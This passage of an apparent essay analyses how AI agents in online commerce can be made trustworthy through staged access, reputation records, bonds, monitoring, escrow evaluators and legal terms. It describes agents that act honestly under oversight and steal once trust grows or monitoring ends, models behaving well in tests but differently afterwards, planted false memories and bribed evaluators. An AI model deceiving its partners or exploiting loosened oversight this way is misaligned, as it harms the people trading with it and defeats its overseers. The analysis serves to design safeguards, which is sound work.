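The slowest growth that achieves this is 2.9%, the same rate at which a thief begins to wait. The rates match because a user that finds it worthwhile to put off stealing for one period will put it off again in the next, for as long as the growth continues. Such a user never steals if growth never ends, but otherwise it only postpones the theft, and its conduct until then looks exactly the same.

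Access can't grow forever. At 5% per period, $100 of access becomes more than $10,000 after 95 periods and more than $1 million after 189. Knowing when growth will end doesn't lead a partner to cheat from the first period, the way knowing the final week does in the data swap, because 5% growth still makes waiting worthwhile. The partner instead steals when access reaches its maximum, which is when theft does the most damage.

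A provider that plans to stop raising access needs another incentive to replace the growth. In this example, it could make honest use at the ceiling worth at least 0.12x per period instead of 0.1x, perhaps by charging long-standing users less. Or it could limit what anyone can take at once to less than 0.67x, the value of continued honesty without growth. A provider that does neither would be safer with a lower ceiling.

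The instalments in Pitchford and Snyder's scheme shrink as their sum approaches a fixed total. In Watson's model, the stakes can grow because the relationship has no such total. They start small because neither partner knows the other's intentions.

### What people do

People don't calculate like this, but several experiments suggest that starting small helps them too. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students play 1,100 two-stage prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. In each stage, a player could take some points or give three times as many to the other player. The points available to take totaled 10 across the two stages, and a computer varied how many were available in the second.

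The players earned most when the second stage held 60% of the stakes. At that split, their joint payoff averaged 32.7 points, compared with 25.4 when everything was at stake in the first stage and 24.2 when everything was at stake in the second. A curve fitted to all the results gave 65% as the best second-stage share, or 68% in the last ten of the 20 rounds.

Many players here also cooperated while the stakes were small and defected once they were large. When the second stage held 90% of the stakes, players cooperated 78% of the time in the first stage and 8% of the time in the second. In games with something at stake in both stages, 232 pairs cooperated in the first stage, and only 26 of those pairs cooperated again in the second. Starting small raised payoffs, but even the best split of the stakes between the two stages captured less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation.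 Cooperation in the first stage was poor evidence of what a player would do in the second, when defecting could no longer jeopardize a later stage.

In a follow-up experiment, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (*Building rational cooperation on their own*, 2019) let the players choose how to split the stakes between the two stages. Each player proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two at random. In the first six rounds, 36% of players tended to put the larger share in the second stage, and in the last six rounds 54% did. The best share to put in the second stage was again about 66%, or 62% in the later rounds.

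Players also seemed to benefit from the act of choosing the split. In the last ten rounds, players who set their own stakes earned about 10% more than those who had random ones. Better splits explained some of that, but when Andreoni and colleagues compared games with the same, roughly even splits, the gain was about 19%. A proposal may reveal something about the person who makes it, or the more cooperative players may have chosen the balanced games. Among AI agents, a proposal would be a useful signal only until those planning to defect learned to propose the same schedule as everyone else, which they could do without giving anything up.

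Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested whether the pace of the increase matters. They put 256 people in Beijing into groups of four that stayed together for 12 periods. In each period, members chose whether to pay a fixed stake into a common pool. If all four paid, each got the stake back and the same amount again, but if anyone held out, those who had paid lost their money. Here is how often groups succeeded in the final period, when the stakes were equally high for all of them:

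| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low, followed by a sudden jump | 33.3% |
| Rising step by step | 61.1% |

A low start helped much less if the stakes then jumped. But nobody in this game could gain by cheating, since a member who expected the other three to pay did best by paying too. The experiment therefore shows that gradual steps can overcome mutual doubt, but it doesn't show whether they can overcome temptation. When Ye and colleagues reshuffled the groups, people whose stakes had risen gradually were 12.2 percentage points more likely to pay at first, but they became less willing once their new partners let them down.

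*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) provides the best evidence against starting small as a general rule. It compares games in which a player could trust a partner a little, moderately or fully with games in which the only options were full trust or none. In the basic version, full trust earned the player 56 points if the partner was honest and nothing if the partner cheated, while refusing to trust earned 24. The games had no fixed end, because trust has little room to grow gradually when both players know the end is getting closer.

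The option of gradual trust raised joint payoffs in only one of four such comparisons. In that one, some partners were computers programmed always to cheat, and trusting brought a relatively low return. In the other three, most players were willing to trust fully when they had no smaller option, so small steps either made no difference or held back trade that would have gone well anyway. Kartal and colleagues suggest that microcredit lenders, who often start borrowers on very small loans, might be too cautious for the same reason. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban and Rigdon, 2008) also found mixed results when comparing growing investments with other arrangements.

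Together, the experiments support starting small when cheats are common and a failed deal is expensive. An anonymous agent market probably meets both conditions more often than a university laboratory does. A provider whose users are mostly known firms has less reason to make them start with small stakes.

### Haggling over the terms

Two parties must agree on a schedule's starting level, pace and price before they can follow it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that agreement is harder when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. He was writing about states, which bargain over a treaty and then have to enforce it. A longer relationship gives them more to lose by breaking the treaty, but also more to gain from better terms, and so more reason to hold out for them. Fearon thinks this may explain the early arms competition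 of the Cold War better than the standard theory of repeated games.

The same trade-off appears in the data swap, where honest trade is worth $10 a week to each side. Suppose one agent thinks it can get an extra $1 a week by refusing to start until the other gives in. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a one-week delay costs it $10 and gains it only $9, so it accepts the terms on offer. At 0.99, it would hold out for nine weeks. Both agents may reason this way, and the patient agents that would make the most reliable partners also have the most reason to wait.

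This matters more when two agents of similar standing negotiate a private deal than when a provider posts the same terms for everyone and users can only accept or decline. The problem does not arise in Hua and Watson's model because the provider fully controls the schedule. Standard schedules that both sides already accept would give negotiating agents less to argue about.

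## The case for reputation as something worth keeping

Starting small works only if the same partners keep dealing with each other, and many agents will buy from a seller once and never come back. If the soil agent sells to a different start-up every week, no customer can punish it by taking next week's business elsewhere. A public record could solve this, because each new customer could look up how the agent treated earlier ones.

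The case for reputation is easiest to see with an agent that keeps one name, as an established data firm's agent might, because a record can attach to that name. Sceptics object that an agent has no such lasting identity.

### Honest with one partner for the sake of the next

Biologists call this mechanism indirect reciprocity: someone who helps one partner later gets help from others who have heard about it. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out in 1998 how widely the news has to travel. Suppose that helping costs c and is worth b to the partner, and that everyone helps unless they know that the partner is a cheat. Write q for the chance that a partner knows the record. An honest agent gives and receives help at every turn, so it earns b − c. A cheat gives nothing and gets help only from those who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b on average. Honesty pays when b − c is greater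 than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c / b

A batch in the data swap costs $70 to prepare and is worth $80 to the agent that receives it, so an agent earns more by being honest if more than 87.5% of partners know its record. The threshold for the discount factor is the same when two fixed partners swap every week, because the chance that the next partner knows the record replaces the chance that the same partner comes back.

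If a batch cost only $20 to prepare, it would be enough for a quarter of partners to know an agent's record. Public records can therefore support trade in things that are cheap to supply and valuable to receive, such as a copy of an existing dataset, with far fewer informed partners than trade on thin margins requires.

Few people would research a seller before spending 5 cents, but a software agent can look up a record before every payment if the lookup is cheap enough. Most agents, however, have no record yet. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating agents on blockchains. By 13 May 2026, fewer than 5% of the agents registered on Ethereum (1,559 of 32,343) had received any rating, compared with 56% on Base. Many registered agents have never offered a service, so the rated share is probably higher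 among those that have.

The record also has to show why an agent refused to help. If it lists only who helped and who didn't, an agent that turns away a known cheat will look like a cheat itself. The reason matters less when agents sell for money, because a seller that declines an order has not taken anyone's payment.

If the parties also split the exchange into rounds, a record can be worth less than the whole deal and still deter defection. In the four-round soil sale, a record worth $5 to each side would be enough.

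### What a good record earns

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that brings in income for as long as its owner maintains it. The model describes an agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the agent's average rating, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports that average. After each period, the new rating enters the average with a fixed weight, and older ratings count for a little less.

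Level and maturity together determine how much business the agent attracts. In the numerical version of the model, the agent's volume, as a share of the largest possible volume, is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 gets 30% of the maximum when its maturity is 0.1 and 90% when its maturity is 0.9. Weak evidence suggests that real agents' business follows their ratings. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found a positive association between activity and adjusted reputation on Ethereum, but the association is not strictly causal.

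In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee on the volume, minus the cost of doing the job well, and better work brings better ratings and more business later. Theft brings in a much larger share of the volume, but only for that period. The thief then pays any cost of re-entering the market and continues from a worse position, either under its old name with a damaged record or under a new name with almost no record. It can steal again whenever that is profitable. The penalty was harsher in the access example, where the provider was assumed to shut a thief out for good.

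Gatta and colleagues prove that a better record never makes its holder worse off, so reputation is an asset. But a dishonest agent may still sacrifice its reputation if it can steal enough by doing so.

### Why trust can make theft more tempting

A better record brings in more volume, which raises both the agent's future income and the amount it can take today. The access example shows which of the two grows faster. The honest user earns 0.1x per period and the thief takes 0.8x once, where x is now the volume that the record attracts. Suppose that ratings change slowly, so an honest agent's volume stays about the same from one period to the next. Gatta and colleagues call this the small-update regime. The gain from stealing instead of staying honest, which they call the temptation, is then

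0.8x − 0.1x / (1 − δ) − k + N

Here k is the cost of re-entry and N is the value today of everything the thief expects to earn afterwards. If a theft always sends the agent back to the same newcomer's position, neither depends on x. Write θ for the share of volume that a thief can take and f for the honest fee. Temptation then grows with trust when

θ > f / (1 − δ)

With θ at 0.8 and f at 0.1, this holds for any discount factor below 0.875, as in the original example. But the size of x now matters, because k and N stay fixed while x grows. The table shows when an agent steals if newcomers start with $1 of volume:

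| Discount factor | Re-entry is free | Re-entry costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | At any volume | Above about $33 |
| 0.90 | Below $36 | Never |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.85 and a $5 re-entry cost is honest at low volumes, because a theft would barely cover the cost of coming back, but it steals once people trust it with more than $33. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and free re-entry does the opposite. At low volumes it does better by repeatedly stealing $0.80 under new names, but it becomes honest once its record attracts more than $36, because the record is then worth keeping. A good record therefore makes some agents safer and others more dangerous, and a customer who sees only the record can't tell which kind it is dealing with.

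Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. In their baseline case, the honest fee is 6% of volume and a thief can take 70%. Re-entry costs 5% of the largest possible volume, and a newcomer starts with 1% of the largest possible volume. At a discount factor of 0.9, the honest future is worth 60% of volume, less than the 70% a thief can take, so the temptation to steal grows as an agent is trusted with more volume. According to the formula, agents stay honest until they handle about 45% of the largest possible volume and steal above that level.

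When each new rating had a weight of only 0.1%, the full solution matched the formula closely. As Gatta and colleagues raised the weight to 1%, 10% and then 20%, the boundary between honesty and theft moved away from the predicted one, and in parts of the range temptation stopped rising with reputation. Raising the discount factor from 0.925 to 0.975 reduced the share of possible records at which theft was the better choice. These results are for a simulated agent whose ratings always reflect the quality of its work, an assumption that favors reputation more than real market conditions would.

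### How large a bond has to be

A bond is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves, like the $5 deposits in the soil sale. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the bond is a fixed share of the volume the agent handles, so it grows with the amount the agent could steal.

Suppose an agent posts a bond of B, and locking up each dollar costs it a per period in lost interest or other uses. If it steals, it gets 0.8x − B − k this period. If it stays honest, it gets 0.1x − aB. Theft brings in no more than honesty, even within this one period, when

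B ≥ (0.7x − k) / (1 − a)

If re-entry and locking up money cost nothing, the bond threshold is 0.7x, or $70 on $100 of access. A re-entry cost of $5 lowers it to $65. This condition is the right test for a complete stranger because it does not include the discount factor. A bond of this size therefore deters even a controller that plans to retire its agent tomorrow.

An agent with a record to lose needs a much smaller bond. If a theft ends all future business, the user with a discount factor of 0.85 loses 0.67x of honest income, so the bond has to cover only the remaining 0.13x, or about $13 on $100. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline case, with a locking cost of 3% per period and a discount factor of 0.9, the one-period test requires a bond of about 61% of volume. Counting the future income a thief would lose reduces this to about 8%. Perhaps the best argument for keeping records, even where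 they can't deter theft alone, is that they make bonds affordable.

Each dollar locked up in a bond costs an honest agent a / (1 − δ) over its whole future, while forfeiting that dollar costs $1. So if a is greater than 1 − δ, a larger bond can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the model, this never creates new situations in which theft pays, as long as honest work stays profitable after the cost of the bond. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the bond is so expensive that honest work becomes unprofitable.

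For short deals this cost is small. At 5% interest a year, locking up $70 for a week costs about 7 cents, although a small start-up may not have $70 for every deal it wants to make. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on bonds, or accepting assets that have few other uses. They also find that honest agents put less effort into their work as the required bond rises, because extra business earns them less. They advise setting the bond no higher than needed to prevent theft.

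### Losing the whole record or keeping a damaged one

A single theft barely lowers a reputation based on average ratings. For example, if an agent has a level and maturity of 0.9 and each new rating has a weight of 10%, getting the worst possible rating for a theft lowers its level to 0.81. Its maturity hardly changes, and its volume drops by only about 5%. If it had to start again under a new name, with a level and maturity of 0.01, it would lose 99% of its volume.

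Gatta and colleagues prove that, for any given value of future business, theft becomes more attractive the more of its record an agent keeps afterward. In their full solution, too, theft is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the thief has to start over. To deter theft through reputation, a market should therefore cancel an agent's record after a proven theft instead of averaging the theft into it like a poor rating.

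A thief whose record is cancelled loses more when the market treats newcomers worse. This is why new names that are easy to get weaken reputation, as the economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001. Cancelling records also makes a false accusation far more damaging. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a customer could report failures that never happened to drive a competitor out of the market. If one report can erase a record built over years of good conduct, someone has to check the report first.

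### Authority that grows with the record

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind for agents that hand work to other agents or to people, combines reputation with staged access. Under its "graduated authority", less trusted agents face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is a public history, from trust, the private threshold that each customer sets for a particular task, so the same record might qualify an agent to fetch weather data but not to move money.

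An agent above a certain score could hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. In fields such as healthcare, no matter how good its record, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only with a human's approval. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, the system would immediately cancel its permissions and those it had passed on to other agents.

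The framework also has an agent deposit a bond before it starts work. The work counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period by posting a matching bond. A panel of people or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't settle. If an error comes to light after the deadline, the money can no longer be recovered, but the agent's score still falls. A seller of soil readings therefore has a reason to correct a faulty batch even months after being paid.

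Loosening the limits can create the problem that Gatta and colleagues describe. Suppose a new agent under oversight can steal at most 0.5x, and a trusted agent without oversight can steal 0.8x. At a discount factor of 0.85, an honest future is worth 0.67x, so the agent stays honest under oversight and steals once it ends. Its good record was therefore partly a result of the oversight.

It is safer to let total volume grow while capping each transaction. An agent that handles $100 per period in ten transactions of $10, each checked before the next begins, can steal only $8 before somebody notices, and it would then lose $67 of future income. If customers discover the theft only after the tenth transaction, the cap achieves nothing. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their framework, so it is unknown how quickly the limits could safely be loosened in practice.

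An agent can also inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or card, for each type of work. Each entry includes how strictly someone checked the result. Software then uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it has, how large a bond it must post and how closely to check its work.

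Their example is a security audit of a program that holds $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, all checked by automatic scanners. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 expert-reviewed security audits with an 85% success rate. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. With a separate card for each type of task, its debugging record doesn't count towards the audit, and the system either rejects it or requires a larger bond.

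Separate cards make it harder for an agent to build trust on low-value jobs and then use it to steal on high-value ones, but they also make honest agents start from nothing in every new field. Chishti and colleagues call this cold start an open problem and suggest larger bonds, restricted first jobs or demonstration tasks. Their proposal is untested, and the example shows that a record has limits as a deterrent. An auditor that finds a flaw could exploit it instead of reporting it, and the future income from a record of 30 audits is unlikely to match even a modest share of $10 million.

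### The ERC-8004 registries

*ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, is the most developed attempt to give agents a record that follows them from one market to another. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft in August 2025. They wanted security to be proportional to the value at risk, so that ordering a pizza would need less security than getting a medical diagnosis. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* reports that the authors listed on the project's website come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google. The standard doesn't handle payments, and it lets each market decide how to use the records.

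One of its three parts, the identity registry, gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and where to reach it. The owner can transfer the token, so a controller about to leave the market might sell a good reputation instead of ruining it with a final theft. However, a buyer could want the reputation in order to commit such a theft.

The reputation registry collects clients' ratings of agents. In the version in use, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, a rating has a number, which may be negative, and up to two labels for what it measures. It can also link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment. Clients can revoke a rating but can't erase it, and anyone can post a response. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it.

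The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might run the job again with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof or evidence from secure hardware. The registry would matter most for valuable tasks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three main blockchains they studied.

An earlier revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This kept out some spam, but an agent that planned to cheat could withhold the authorisation. The current version lets almost anyone post a rating, so an agent can no longer stop its victims from rating it, but people who have never dealt with the agent can rate it too.

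By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings can't yet serve as a basis for trust. Some clients use the "review" label for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. The built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of the ratings it accepts, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. The standard's designers expected others to build services that weigh the reviewers and filter out the bad ones, but no such services exist yet.

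At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain come with no evidence of a payment or a task. Posting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, and one top rating is enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90. Ratings this cheap undermine the case for reputation, because a record is worth keeping only if it is expensive to replace. An agent that can rebuild its score for less than a cent has no reason to pass up a profitable theft to protect it.

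Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a median or trimmed average, proof of a real transaction behind each rating, and a cost for each rating that rises with the rating's influence. A median would help a lot, since an attacker would need to supply about half of an agent's ratings to control the result. Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because a controller can pay itself, as probably happens in much of the x402 trade.

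## The case for limits and binding commitments in place of reputation

Better averages and proof of payment would improve agents' ratings, but some critics think no rating system can work for language-model agents, because these agents lack the properties that make reputation effective among people. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) makes this case most fully and proposes limiting and monitoring agents instead. Others would make agreements enforceable through escrow, rules written into code, or legal terms attached to each payment.

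### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues start from the observation that reputation both informs customers and punishes misconduct. Passengers may avoid an Uber driver with a low rating, and the company may remove a driver whose rating falls below a threshold. They list eight conditions that such a system needs, and argue that four features of language-model agents break all of them:

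| Condition | What reputation needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the rating will do the next job | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, shifting persona |
| Iteration | The same party comes back for more business | Replaceable parts, shifting persona |
| Memory | The party and its community remember what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
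| Observability | Others can learn what the party did | Replaceable parts, shifting persona |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad record is costly to the party that has it | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and behave better | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory, tools and the code that connects them, and its controller can replace any of these. The soil agent's controller could switch to a cheaper model overnight and keep the rating earned with the old one. Hu and colleagues object that identity schemes such as ERC-8004 label a name or a payment address without checking the components behind it. An aircraft's tail number is more informative, because modifying an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires a new certificate.

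An agent's persona can change even if its parts don't. One study that Hu and colleagues cite found that telling a model to play a particular character could make its output up to six times as toxic. Personas also drift during long conversations, and some models behave well in tests but differently afterwards.

Memory is detachable because a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so anything it remembers is stored in text or a database that someone else can edit. Hu and colleagues imagine a virtual jail, in which a controller writes into an agent's instructions that it has been punished. The agent may produce convincing remorse, but the punishment has no further effect once the controller clears the text. Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which outside attackers used ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

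Finally, copying is nearly free, so a controller can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds.

Hu and colleagues compare an agent's rating to a credit score for a person with dissociative identity disorder, because different identities may act under the name that holds the score. They think such ratings do harm because users will trust a highly rated agent with more important work, people will blame the score instead of the controller, and regulators will feel less pressure to demand real safeguards. An agent could also complete thousands of tiny deals in a few hours and then use that record to cheat on a large one.

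### Monitoring agents instead of rating them

The proposed alternative to reputation has three parts. Configuration binding would use cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with what its controller declared it would do. If the two diverged, the system would automatically restrict, isolate or shut down the agent.

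Configuration binding still leaves a role for reputation. Under the proposal, any change to an agent's parts triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation, which implies that an unchanged agent has a reputation worth keeping. The reset would deal with a controller who secretly switches to a cheaper model, but it would also penalise honest upgrades. Suppose updates wipe an agent's record in one period out of 20, and rebuilding it takes so long that the agent might as well leave the market. This has the same effect as wrongly shutting out an honest user 5% of the time in the access example, which was enough to make theft profitable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem of deciding how small a change should count.

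It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. The Nairobi start-up can limit what its own agent hands over without anyone's permission, but it can't look inside the soil agent. Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, deliberately lets each side hide its internal workings. Cryptographic proofs might confirm an agent's configuration without revealing it, but the other controller would still have to agree to supply them. Reid and colleagues say that controls in open environments move beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys an agent and depend on shared infrastructure and collective action.

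Even a perfect monitor would have trouble detecting fraud in the soil sale, because an agent that promises to send a file of readings and then sends one has done what it declared, whether or not anyone took the measurements. Monitoring works better for violations that are visible in the agent's own actions, such as opening a forbidden file or spending more than its limit.

### Punishing the controller

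The main reply to Hu and colleagues is that a punishment only has to affect the controller, who persists and cares about income, and not the program. The incentive in Gatta and colleagues' model works this way, so it holds even if the software feels and remembers nothing. A controller with $100 of future income at risk has good reason to choose a reliable model, instruct it carefully and check its work.

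This reply meets four of the eight conditions directly, because the controller comes back for more business, remembers what happened, loses money when its record suffers, and can learn from what happens to other controllers. The controller also has a persistent identity, as long as the record follows the controller and not just a name the agent uses.

The reply leaves three conditions unmet:

- **Costly identity.** A controller that can cheaply return under another name may lose little by ruining the old one.
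- **Observability.** Having a controller doesn't make fabricated readings any easier to detect.
- **Behavioural continuity.** A controller has an incentive to keep its agent's behaviour steady, but the company that supplies the model may update it without notice, and an attacker may hijack the agent.

Hu and colleagues answer that controllers are becoming harder to punish, a process they call principal erosion. At Level 1, an identifiable operator runs the agent and can bear the consequences, so Hu and colleagues accept that the reply works. At Level 2, agents delegate to other agents, and the person at the top takes the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. At Level 3, nobody is left to punish, because other agents created the agent or its owner abandoned it while it was running. They cite software agents that already control their own blockchain wallets, and think the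 web is heading towards Levels 2 and 3.

Level 2 seems less damaging to deterrence than Hu and colleagues suggest. If the soil agent hires a subcontractor that fabricates readings, the agent's controller may not deserve all the blame, but losing customers still gives the controller a reason to pick subcontractors more carefully or require a bond from them. The incentive fails only if the controller can't tell good subcontractors from bad ones and can't make them pay for failures. Level 3 is a real gap. An ownerless agent might have income to protect, but whether it did so would depend entirely on its software. The paper gives no estimate of how much trade such agents do, and a cautious buyer could refuse to deal with them.

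Hu and colleagues' replies to two other objections are sound but limited. The first objection is that companies have no bodies either, yet care about their reputations. They reply that a company's shareholders, executives and employees suffer when it misbehaves. But that also supports the case for punishing the controllers of AI agents, who are in much the same position. The second objection is that models are becoming more stable. They reply that this helps only with the shifting persona, and that the other three features remain. If future models learn continuously from experience, punishment might have a lasting effect on them, but their behaviour would also keep changing, which would make a record of it less informative.

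They concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but they would count this as economic regulation, not reputation. They also accept that RepuNet, an experimental reputation system, worked among simulated agents because its designers gave them fixed identities and stable configurations. A marketplace that verifies its sellers could recreate much of that. The argument is therefore strong against anonymous ratings on the open internet but much weaker against records tied to a known controller.

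Arbel and colleagues have a different reason for thinking that pressure on controllers isn't enough. They expect AI agents to pursue goals in ways their controllers can't predict, and a penalty can't make someone prevent what they couldn't foresee. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits, so victims could sue it.

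Reputation also doesn't compensate victims. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on agent identity in China, observes that reputation "deters and informs but does not redress". A start-up that pays $80 for fabricated readings can leave a terrible rating, but the rating won't recover the money. For actions with legal consequences, the paper calls for a reliable way to trace an agent's actions to a specific legal person, with due process controlling who can use it.

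### Escrow and the evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to pay for jobs through a program on a blockchain. The client names an evaluator and locks up the payment. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. The evaluator then marks the job as complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. The proposal dates from February 2026 and is still a draft.

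The evaluator alone decides whether the work was done. It can be another agent, a program that runs a fixed test, or the client itself. If the soil buyer acts as its own evaluator, it can inspect the readings, reject them, take back its $80 and keep a copy. The seller has then spent $60 preparing the readings and receives no payment, so the escrow protects the seller only if the buyer is not the evaluator.

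An independent evaluator can also be wrong or dishonest, and the draft provides no appeal. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can reclaim the money even if the provider has submitted the work. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce in *SoK* and found that none fully guaranteed that an honest provider could get good work accepted. None fully guaranteed that bad work would be refused either, although seven guaranteed this under extra assumptions.

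A separate survey of security in agent commerce, also titled *SoK* (2026), describes ways to corrupt the evaluator. A provider could bribe the evaluator, or one controller could secretly run both the provider and the evaluator. An attacker could also flood the pool of evaluators with identities it controls, or insert a malicious evaluator while a job is being assigned.

In the soil sale, a seller that fabricates the readings saves $60, so it could bribe the evaluator with up to $60 and be no worse off than if it had worked honestly. Contributors to the online discussion of *ERC-8183* suggest assigning evaluators at random and making them post a bond. If one bribe in four were detected, the bond would have to exceed $240, three times the price of the job, to deter a $60 bribe.

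Even honest evaluators find some work hard to judge. In the same *ERC-8183* discussion, a developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 reported that most of the difficulty lay in the evaluator, especially for research and creative work. Another team had three language models from different companies judge 50 clear and 50 borderline test cases. The models were unanimous on 49 of the clear cases but disagreed on 10 of the borderline ones. Using several judges helps reveal hard cases, but it won't catch an error they all share.

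For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or a bond. The escrow then shifts the problem of trust from the seller to the evaluator. This can still help, because an evaluator that judges thousands of jobs has more future income to lose than a seller that may never return, and a market has fewer evaluators than sellers to watch.

### Rules written into code

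*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a whole economy in which agents vote on rules for their joint work and software on a blockchain enforces them. Every agent has a registered human owner who deposits money and bears the penalties. This links each agent to its controller, which ratings on the open internet do not do.

The method of checking work depends on the task. If all correct results for a task would be identical, software compares digital fingerprints. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and the system compares their results. People decide contested cases. An override panel of at least five people can also freeze agents, punish their owners and change the basic rules.

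Human judges would probably have to decide whether soil readings were fabricated, because a fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed, and a second agent can't repeat the measurements without its own sensors in the same fields. Ruan and Zhang say they can't guarantee the judges' competence. Software can freeze suspicious work without waiting for the judges, but the system has no defence left if the judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

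The panel members also post bonds. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of the project's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But someone who stood to gain the project's full value would still profit from bribing them, so the bonds would have to be larger to prevent this.

AgentCity also uses reputation. An agent's past performance affects which jobs it wins and can raise or lower its pay by up to 25%. Ruan and Zhang plan to test the design with up to 1,000 simulated agents, but they hadn't chosen the main language model when they published the plan, so the case for the design is still theoretical.

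### Legal terms attached to a payment

A third approach connects agents to existing courts and arbitrators. The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, records the terms of a deal in a form that both sides can later prove. A buyer's agent retrieves the terms before paying and checks them against a digital fingerprint, which is then stored with the payment so that neither side can later substitute an altered version. At higher levels of the protocol, the buyer signs the terms, and the seller names the applicable law and a way to resolve disputes.

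Under *Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol, the parties may choose arbitration, escrow, automated checks before payment, or reputation. The protocol itself doesn't determine whether anyone did the work. If the parties choose arbitration, an arbitrator makes that decision, and any remedy for a mistaken ruling depends on the arbitration rules and the law they chose. Courts generally allow only narrow challenges to such rulings.

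The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It supplies evidence of what the parties agreed, which an arbitrator or court can use, but that evidence can't show whether the soil readings are real.

The law is also unsettled. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that no binding authority establishes whether an agent commits its controller to a service's published terms merely by using the service. A signature makes consent easier to prove, but a court may still ask whether the agent had authority to sign. Arbitration has one clear advantage for international trade, because a treaty, the New York Convention, generally makes arbitration rulings easier to enforce abroad than court judgments.

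None of this helps much against an anonymous seller or in a dispute too small to litigate. For large numbers of small payments, the protocol's guidance suggests having a trusted program check delivery before or around the time of payment. Legal terms are more useful to identifiable companies whose agents make large purchases, and those companies already have the most access to courts.

### What contracts leave out

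Even an honest judge can enforce only what the contract covers. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, imagine two firms whose agents develop software together. Each agent can put in high effort, put in low effort, or contribute nothing and still take the benefits. A contract can rule out contributing nothing. But if nobody can verify effort, self-interested agents choose low effort, even though each would be better off if both worked hard.

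The soil sale can produce the same second-best result. Suppose an evaluator can confirm that the readings are genuine, but not that the seller cleaned them carefully. Skipping careful cleaning cuts the seller's cost from $60 to $40 and the readings' value to the buyer from $100 to $70. A buyer that expects this might pay $55 instead of $80. The sale still goes ahead, but each side gains $15 instead of $20.

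Huang and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable when a contract must apply the same rule to situations that call for different actions and self-interest prevents the best outcome in at least some of them. The proof relies mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the loss. They accept that the result doesn't hold if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. The theorem therefore shows how contracts fall short, but not how often they do.

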